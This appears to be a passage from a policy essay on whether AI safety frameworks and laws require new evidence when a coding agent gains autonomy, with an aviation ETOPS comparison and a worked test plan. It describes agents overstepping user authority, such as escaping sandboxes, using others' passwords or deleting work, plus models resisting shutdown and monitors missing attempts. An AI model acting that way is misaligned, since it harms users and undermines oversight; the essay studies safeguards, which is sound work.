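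The framework may soon change. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described three stages: research in a sandbox, use by staff, and release to the public. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, and judges whether the protections are sufficient for "the model's capabilities and access". This comes closer to requiring new evidence when permissions change, since it would apply when a model leaves a sandbox for employees' computers. The rule would not require a review when a product already on sale gets a new default, because the model stays in the last stage.

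Anthropic relies more on a schedule. Since version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026, it has promised regular Risk Reports on all its publicly deployed models. Under version 3.4, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), these come every three to six months. Anthropic also publishes an extra analysis in two situations:

- It releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public.
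- It finds that a model used inside the company could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has analysed. It then has 30 days to publish.

The same model with a new default would meet neither condition. An earlier promise also depended on the model. Anthropic committed to a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, according to its published history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

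Another provision of Anthropic's policy could apply to permission changes. If a Risk Report describes a protection, Anthropic will either keep to that description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in a later report. It will also try to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. If a report listed manual approval as a protection, Anthropic would have to disclose that it had changed the default, but the disclosure might come six months later if the change came just after a report.

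One of Anthropic's thresholds depends partly on how people use a model. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and that have some capacity to act autonomously and conceal what they are doing. Broader permissions could therefore push an existing model over the threshold. But it concerns only sabotage that substantially and irreversibly raises the odds of a global catastrophe, and Anthropic expects this to matter mostly inside AI companies at first.

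Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that misaligned models are less likely to cause a catastrophe through external use than through internal use. That seems reasonable, because a model inside Anthropic could interfere with the training of its successors. But it makes the default permissions in a product for ordinary programmers a minor matter under the policy, even if those permissions let an agent damage their files.

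Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses severe risks from "high-impact capabilities". Its latest version, 3.1, added an earlier set of capability levels. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, says that reaching one of these levels triggers an assessment and protections proportionate to the risk. Google DeepMind had already extended its reviews in 2025 to models that may resist shutdown or human control, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025). Accepting a shutdown is part of deference, but a model's ability to resist one does not depend on its permission mode, so capability levels alone would not require a new assessment when the default permission mode changes.

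### The European Union

The EU AI Act has the clearest trigger for reassessing a product that changes while its model stays the same. It defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that the provider did not foresee in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a high-risk system is modified in this way, the provider must reassess whether it conforms to the Act.

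High-risk uses, such as screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness, require human oversight. If an agent that screens applicants asked a recruiter to approve each rejection, and its provider then made auto-approval the default, the change could well count as substantial. The provider could avoid a second assessment if the original one had also covered auto-approval.

Customers can also trigger the duty, because a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's obligations. This could apply to an employer that switches off approvals in a hiring tool.

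These provisions don't apply to most coding agents, because helping a programmer edit files is not a high-risk use. They also don't apply to anyone yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

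Separate duties for makers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how OpenAI does this. OpenAI says it will update its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined". One example is that "the model's use or integrations into OpenAI's systems materially increase risk". A new default setting could therefore qualify even if the model itself hasn't changed.

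The framework covers four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, including when it evades a user's controls. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox to finish a task fits that definition.

But OpenAI limits the framework to severe harm, such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If agents destroyed $5,000 worth of work for each of 200,000 people, the total would be $1 billion, but no single incident would come close to the threshold. A new default is more likely to cause many small losses than one enormous loss.

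OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, so a new default permission setting alone would not prompt one. Its tiers for loss of control have the same limitation because they describe what a model can do, such as evade monitoring. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

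A more promising provision requires OpenAI to document why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. If OpenAI cited user approval of each consequential action in the justification, removing approval by default would clearly call for a new assessment. Otherwise, OpenAI would have to judge whether the change was material.

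### American states

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a report when they release a new model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law does not define that phrase. It most naturally refers to a change in the model itself, such as further training, so a new setting in a product that uses the model would probably not count.

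SB 53 also requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, so a company's promise to reassess a model when its use changes could become enforceable in California. OpenAI's clause on deployment conditions is in its Preparedness Framework, but the company designates a different document, the Frontier Governance Framework, as its framework under the law. Breaking the clause would therefore probably not violate SB 53 by itself. The nearest promise in the Frontier Governance Framework applies to models subject to the EU Act.

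In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays a similar complaint by Nathan Calvin, who accused Anthropic of creating a weaker compliance framework, with no binding provisions on internal use, alongside its main policy. Internal use matters because employees may get more autonomous agents before customers do, as happened with OpenAI's long-running model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final act largely follows California's approach, so a new default would probably not trigger a report in New York either.

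Older laws can cover how a company runs its agents, whichever model it uses. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed over the Hugging Face breach, accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. It relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab had identified.

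A court could presumably examine a reckless default in the same way. The threat of a lawsuit may encourage developers to test before changing a setting, but it doesn't require them to publish anything in advance. Any evidence disclosed in court would come after users had been harmed.

### Voluntary standards

OpenAI says its approach draws on international standards, including ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. ISO 42001 requires an organisation to assess its AI risks at planned intervals and when significant changes occur. This wording suits the test case better than SB 53's because it isn't limited to model changes. But the organisation decides what is significant, and certification does not require it to publish the assessment. NIST's framework recommends monitoring systems after release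 and managing changes to them, but doesn't specify which changes need new tests.

The table applies each rule to the same model with auto-approval as its new default.

| Rule | Trigger for a new assessment | Does the new default trigger it? | Does it cover an agent that exceeds its user's authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | New frontier models, or a significant change in deployment conditions that makes a report outdated | Possibly, if the report relied on users' approval | Only where severe harm could follow |
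| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | A significantly more capable or riskier model; otherwise a report every three to six months | No, but a later report may have to mention it | Mainly as sabotage that could contribute to a catastrophe |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | Reaching a capability level | Not through capability levels alone | Only in severe cases, such as resisting human control |
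| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | A substantial modification | Possibly for high-risk uses; not for ordinary coding | Yes, for high-risk uses, through requirements such as human oversight |
| EU code of practice as OpenAI applies it; underlying duties since August 2025 | The reasons for accepting a model's risks no longer hold | Only if it materially raises a severe risk | As loss of control, if the harm is severe |
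| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Probably not | As loss of control, if the harm is catastrophic |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | Probably not | Similar to SB 53 |
| ISO 42001, voluntary | Planned intervals and significant changes | Yes, if the organisation considers it significant | Depends on the risks the organisation chooses to assess |

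### Why most triggers depend on the model

Each new model has a name and a release date, so anyone can check whether it came with a report. Product settings change far more often, and a company that had to report on every change would probably produce many thin reports. Evaluating and reporting on model releases alone is already a strain. OpenAI wants automated evaluations that can keep up with its faster releases, and Anthropic decided against publishing a Risk Report with each new model.

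Model triggers also suit the harms that the frameworks were written to prevent. A person who wants help with a cyberattack will choose the loosest settings available, whatever the default is. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said that Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and that the model required stronger safeguards. Astra has this ability whether or not a user approves its commands, so it makes sense to tie the duty to the model.

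Accidents are different because they mostly happen to people who aren't trying to misuse the agent, and many of them never change the default. Suppose 10% of a product's users choose auto-approval when it is optional, and 80% use it once it is the default. Eight times as many people would then have agents that act without asking them, even though the model is the same.

Qu and colleagues' comparison of OpenHands and Claude Code showed that the product around a model also affects how often the model oversteps. Under a trigger based on the model's abilities, a developer could move a model to a product where it oversteps far more without having to run a new test.

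Model triggers can also be unclear, because most depend on a judgement such as whether a model is "significantly more capable" or "substantially modified", which the company usually makes first. Developers have closed some obvious loopholes. Anthropic compares a new model with those it has already analysed, so a series of small improvements should eventually require a new analysis. OpenAI's framework covers minor updates that bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability. But both provisions apply to changes in a model's capabilities, not its permissions.

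Even when a new model triggers a report, the report may not cover the permissions people use, as with Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6. A developer could meet every duty tied to its models on time and still leave users without evidence about auto-approval.

The practical objection to permission triggers is much weaker for defaults and named modes, which developers control and announce, than for users' own allow rules. Between October 2025 and December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI together took about seven major steps of this kind in their coding agents and related apps, or roughly one every two months. Outsiders could date most of these steps as easily as a model release.

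## How could each increase in autonomy be tied to new evidence?

Developers change defaults and named modes rarely enough that they could test each change, but they still have to decide which tests to run and what result is good enough. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, but none reports using one to decide how much autonomy a real product should get. Aviation regulators have used a comparable system since 1985 to decide how far twin-engine airliners may fly from an airport.

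### Deciding when old evidence expires

Feng and colleagues, who ranked agents by the role left to the user, also propose an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, instructions, tools and environment. The developer would give an outside body, such as METR or the UK's AI Security Institute, a working agent and an "autonomy case" (an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at that level and no higher). The outside body would run private tests, then issue the certificate or ask for a new version.

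If the agent or its environment changed, the developer would have to repeat the process to renew the certificate, though minor changes could get a faster review. Feng and colleagues give the example of adding a tool that can alter a database, because it creates new situations in which the agent should ask for approval.

Most existing legal and company triggers depend on the model, so this trigger would catch more permission changes. But it could miss longer runs. An agent already certified to work with nobody watching could go from running for one hour to running for eight with no change in its model, tools, environment or autonomy level.

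Another problem is that the suggested test for assigning a level could reward overstepping. The agent first attempts tasks alone, and a user then gives more and more help until the agent reaches a set success rate. An agent that needs less help gets a higher level. But an agent that borrows a colleague's password needs less help than one that stops to ask for its own, so a certifier would need separate tests of deference. Feng and colleagues propose certificates but report no trial of them.

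Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) suggest a wider set of triggers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They reviewed a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. They recommend that developers state how long a safety case remains valid and what would invalidate it, such as a model update, a jump in ability or a change in deployment scope. They also recommend that these limits be measurable and name the model version and the conditions of use.

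A developer could define deployment scope to include run length and default permissions, so that changing either would reopen the safety case. This matters because a company's own product work may weaken its safety case. Barrett and colleagues point out that DeepMind's safety case relied on Gemini lacking certain abilities, some of which developers deliberately improve. Similarly, a product team may be working to remove the permission prompts that a safety case relies on as a protection.

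Six people have tried the outside review, working about one day a week for three months with little contact with DeepMind. They found only weak support for the safety case's claims about how the model would behave in deployment, and could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide on a release. The validity limits are still only a recommendation.

### Deciding what result is good enough

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe a pattern for safety cases that developers update continually. After each update, the developer argues again that the system remains acceptably safe, using three kinds of support:

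- It followed a set procedure for making the change and can roll it back.
- The new version shows no statistically significant decline from the previous one on safety tests.
- Safety indicators from real use stay within limits that the developer set in advance.

Setting limits in advance is the most useful part, because it stops a developer from deciding afterwards that a bad result was acceptable. The comparison with the previous version is weaker, since differences in small tests are rarely statistically significant. If the old version overstepped in 1 of 100 runs and the new one in 5 of 100, the new version would pass because the difference would not be statistically significant.

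Small increases in the failure rate can also add up. If each of ten updates raised the rate by 10%, it would end up about 2.6 times as high. A developer can avoid both problems by requiring the failure rate to stay below a fixed limit and doing enough runs to show that it does.

Lee and colleagues tested their general approach on 200 synthetic cases, using a system that helps government staff score bids for contracts. The test used a different pattern from the one for continual updates, so it does not show how well the continual-update pattern works.

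*Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) is the most concrete proposal for coding agents. It defines five levels of autonomy, separate from the scale by Feng and colleagues, and the evidence an agent needs to reach each one.

| Level | What the agent may do | What the person does | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Suggest code | Applies every change | None |
| L1 | Edit files in a workspace | Approves the agent's steps | Accurate records of which edits succeeded, and a report of how often work comes back unchecked |
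| L2 | Edit files and hand back work without approval at each step | Reviews unproven or disputed work | Proof or a warning flag for every claim that work is finished, and no leaked credentials |
| L3 | Run several sessions and subagents that build on one another's work | Audits samples | Traceable origins for work passed between sessions, and proof for at least 95% of claims that work is finished |
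| L4 | Merge and deploy code within a set policy | Sets the policy and reviews audits | Signed records for each change, independent tests of the results, and automatic loss of the level if results worsen |

An agent would earn a level of autonomy for one type of task and lose it automatically if a measure crossed its threshold in tests or real use, for instance after a model upgrade. This is the only one of the proposals that specifies how an agent would lose autonomy as well as gain it.

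Khan and K S measured how far one developer's agent was from these standards, using 45 sessions from April to October 2026. They estimate that 23.4% of the stretches of work that changed code ended without an independent check after the last edit. Of the to-do items that the agent marked as complete after editing, 42% had proof, compared with the 95% needed for L3. The data come from one person and one product, and the software recorded that a check had run but not whether it passed.

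Khan and K S built the recording system but not the part that would enforce the levels. They mostly require evidence that the agent finished its work. An agent could delete a colleague's branches, run every test and still meet most of the requirements, so a developer adopting these levels would need to add a limit on overstepping.

### How twin-engine airliners earned longer routes

A twin-engine airliner that loses an engine over an ocean has to reach an airport on the remaining engine. From 1953, US rules generally kept these aircraft within 60 minutes of an airport, measured at their speed on one engine. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) raised the limit to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988 for airlines that met its conditions, according to its *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008). The system is known as ETOPS, originally short for "extended twin-engine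 operations".

The FAA approves each aircraft-engine combination and separately approves each airline's operation. Under the original route, an aircraft type needed 250,000 hours of engine use across the world's fleet. The airline then had to build its own record at each step.

| Longest diversion | Record the airline needs | Limit on engine shutdowns across the world's fleet, per 1,000 engine-hours |
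|---|---|---|
| 75 or 90 minutes | Little or none with that aircraft and engine | FAA judgement at 75 minutes |
| 120 minutes | 12 consecutive months flying that aircraft and engine | 0.05 |
| 180 minutes | 12 consecutive months at 120 minutes | 0.02 |
| Up to 240 minutes, on certain routes | Existing approval for 180 minutes | 0.01 |
| Beyond 240 minutes, on certain routes | 24 consecutive months at 180 minutes or more, including 12 at 240 | 0.01 |

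*Appendix P to Part 121* of the Code of Federal Regulations sets the requirements for the longest flights. A training sheet from ARSA (2024), a trade association for aircraft repair stations, gives the two stricter shutdown limits. Engines have to be five times as reliable on the longest routes as on 120-minute ones, with a limit of one shutdown in 100,000 engine-hours (a rate of 0.01) instead of one in 20,000 (a rate of 0.05).

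Monitoring continues after approval. US federal regulations require an airline to review its whole operation, looking for causes that could affect several engines at once, if its engine shutdown rate over 12 months exceeds a set limit. The limit is 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours for flights up to 120 minutes from an airport, and 0.03 for those between 120 and 180 minutes away. An airline with ten twin-engine aircraft, each flying 4,000 hours a year, would exceed 0.03 after three shutdowns. Three could easily be bad luck, which may be why the rule first requires an investigation.

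Airlines no longer have to wait a year for each step. The FAA also accepts an accelerated route, in which an airline applies six months ahead and proves its maintenance and flight procedures at a series of "review gates" that continue for at least six months after the flights begin. The airline can draw on experience with other aircraft, but it must complete a validation flight that the FAA observes. The FAA wrote in 2008 that most approvals since it issued this guidance had used the accelerated route.

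Regulators disagreed about how much this kind of evidence should count. The Boeing 777 entered service in the United States with approval for 180 minutes, while European regulators limited it to 120 minutes until airlines had flown it for a year.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The main problem is that AI models are replaced too quickly to build up a record like an airliner's. OpenAI released four models for coding agents between November 2025 and March 2026. Under a 12-month rule, each would have been replaced before it qualified for longer runs. The FAA may give an airline credit for experience with a related engine, but experience with a related AI model is a less reliable guide, as GPT-5.3-Codex's poor results in long runs showed.

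Agents can build up experience much faster than airlines, though, because a developer can run hundreds of copies of an agent at once. A rule for agents should therefore count runs instead of months.

Length also affects engines and agents differently. An engine is no more likely to fail because the nearest airport is three hours away instead of two, so a record from 120-minute routes is good evidence about 180-minute ones, but an agent may become more likely to overstep as its run gets longer. For aircraft systems that can run out, aviation rules require enough capacity for the full diversion plus a margin. A 207-minute diversion, for example, requires cargo fire suppression that lasts at least 222 minutes. An agent's memory of its instructions is more like the fire suppression than the engines, so the developer needs to test it over the full length of a run.

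Engine shutdowns are also easy to count, while deciding whether an agent overstepped requires a judgement about what its user wanted. Copies of a model share the same weaknesses, so one malicious web page could mislead thousands of them at once. An airline needs the FAA's permission before it flies a longer route, but a user can often give an agent more freedom with one keystroke.

### An example: from 30 minutes to eight hours

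Suppose a developer offers a coding agent that works for up to 30 minutes while a user approves its commands. The developer now wants to offer eight-hour overnight runs with an automated reviewer. At one action every ten seconds, the longest run would grow from 180 actions to 2,880. The numbers below are illustrative, and an agent that could do more damage would need stricter ones.

**The claim.** The developer first writes down what it intends to show:

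> This version of the agent, with this reviewer and this model for summarising its history, can work unattended for up to eight hours on a copy of a project. It has no production passwords and can reach only a fixed list of websites. It will attempt a serious unauthorised action in fewer than 1% of runs and succeed in fewer than 0.1%.

An action is serious if it destroys or exposes something that nobody can easily restore. If 0.1% of runs had a serious failure, a user who started a run every working night would see one about every four and a half years. The claim has separate limits for attempts and successes because attempts depend on the agent's deference, while successes also depend on the safeguards.

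**Tests at full length.** The developer then runs the agent on 300 different tasks that each take about eight hours. The tasks should include chances to go wrong:

- a limit stated only at the start, such as "don't touch the billing folder", in a run long enough for the software to summarise the conversation several times
- another person's password within reach when the agent's own access fails
- a question that only the user could answer, at a time when nobody is there.

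In the last case, a deferential agent would leave that part undone and say so in its report. The developer checks every action the agent proposed, including those the reviewer blocked, and whether the final report is accurate. By the rule of three, 300 runs without a serious attempt would support the 1% limit.

The developer can also use the logs to help separate the effects of run length and removing the person. Serious attempts in the first 30 minutes suggest that the agent was already making them in supervised runs, where users may have refused them. If they appear only after several hours, run length is the more likely cause, and the developer could offer two-hour runs while it works on the problem.

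The safeguards need their own test. The developer plants 300 serious actions at different points in long runs and counts how many get past both the sandbox and the reviewer. If no more than 20 do, the true miss rate is probably below 10%. If the agent attempts a serious action in 1% of runs and the safeguards miss 10% of those attempts, about 0.1% of runs would have a serious failure.

Anthropic's reviewer has published miss rates of 11% and 17%, so it would probably fail this test on its own. The developer would then have to improve the reviewer or tighten the sandbox before increasing autonomy.

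**A trial with a small group.** Multiplying the two rates assumes that the safeguards catch the agent's own attempts as often as the planted ones. They may do worse, because a reviewer and an agent can misread the same vague request in the same way. A small trial tests the estimate directly. If 200 volunteers with good backups each start one run a night for 15 working nights, the developer gets 3,000 runs. The volunteers should know what could go wrong, and the developer should check the logs itself, because users may not notice a failure.

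**The threshold for going ahead.** The developer offers eight-hour runs to everyone only if the tests pass and the trial has no serious failure, which would support the 0.1% limit. If one occurs, the trial continues to about 4,750 runs, and a second failure ends it. Each person's 15 runs will resemble one another, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the same number of independent runs would provide. The developer publishes the results before the wider release so that users can judge them.

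**The trigger for going back.** The limit returns to 30 minutes, with a person approving actions, in either of two situations:

- The developer changes the agent's model, the reviewer, the summarising model or what the agent can reach. Users can keep the old version for overnight runs while the developer tests the new one.
- The agent makes 20 or more serious attempts in 1,000 consecutive runs. If the true rate were exactly 1%, this would happen by chance in about one block of 1,000 in 300, or roughly once a year for a product with 5,000 runs a week.

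The developer also investigates every serious failure and suspends long runs if several failures have the same cause. This is stricter than the aviation rule, but the developer can shorten runs by changing a setting, while an airline would have to redraw its routes.

### Is testing at full length too slow and costly?

The 300 test runs add up to 2,400 hours of agent time, which 100 copies of the agent running at once would finish in a day. If an hour of agent time cost $20, the runs would cost $48,000. If a screening model flagged ten actions per run and a person took two minutes to check each one, that would add 100 hours of work. A large developer can afford this for each new model. A small one might not be able to, but it could offer shorter runs, which are cheaper to test.

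Outside review would add more delay. The review of DeepMind's safety case took three months, about as long as some models last. Reviewers could instead examine the claim, tests and thresholds once, and the developer could then rerun the tests for each model and publish the results.

Testing becomes impractical when the acceptable risk is very low. To support a claim that an agent fails no more than once in a million runs, a developer would need three million runs without a failure. Barrett and colleagues note that engineers typically aim for a failure probability of around one in a billion when a system could cause severe harm, and that no known method can show this through testing alone. The developer of an agent with access to a power grid or a bank's payment system would have to rely mainly on restricting what the agent can do.

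### Will users simply bypass a strict rule?

If a developer holds back eight-hour runs, some users will write a script that keeps restarting the agent all night with every check turned off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already start in bypass mode. Holding back long runs could therefore leave these users less safe than allowing the runs with an imperfect reviewer.

This is a good argument for offering a new safeguard early to people who have already turned off their checks, but a much weaker one for making it everyone's default. A developer can therefore require much less evidence for the early offer than for the change of default.

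### What can a developer learn only after release?

OpenAI argues for iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in stages and learning from real use before widening access. The strongest argument for it is that real use exposes failures nobody thought to test for. For example, OpenAI's staff ran into failures with its long-running model that more of the same testing might never have found.

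Invented tasks also differ from real work, and can make an agent look worse or better than it is. OpenAI models, for example, respected warnings more often in production than in invented tasks. Waiting for new evidence has a downside too, because some users would run agents with no safeguards in the meantime.

Iterative deployment and evidence gates are compatible. The overnight trial is a staged release, and for decades airlines have used evidence from each step to justify the next. But evidence from one stage supports the next only if users encountered the relevant risk. The feedback OpenAI cited when it gave Codex cloud network access did not meet this condition.

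Before a staged release begins, the developer should also decide which results would stop it. Otherwise, a developer under pressure to ship can call almost any outcome a lesson and continue. The people at risk may include users' colleagues who never agreed to it, so the early stages should limit what the agent can access as well as how many people use it.
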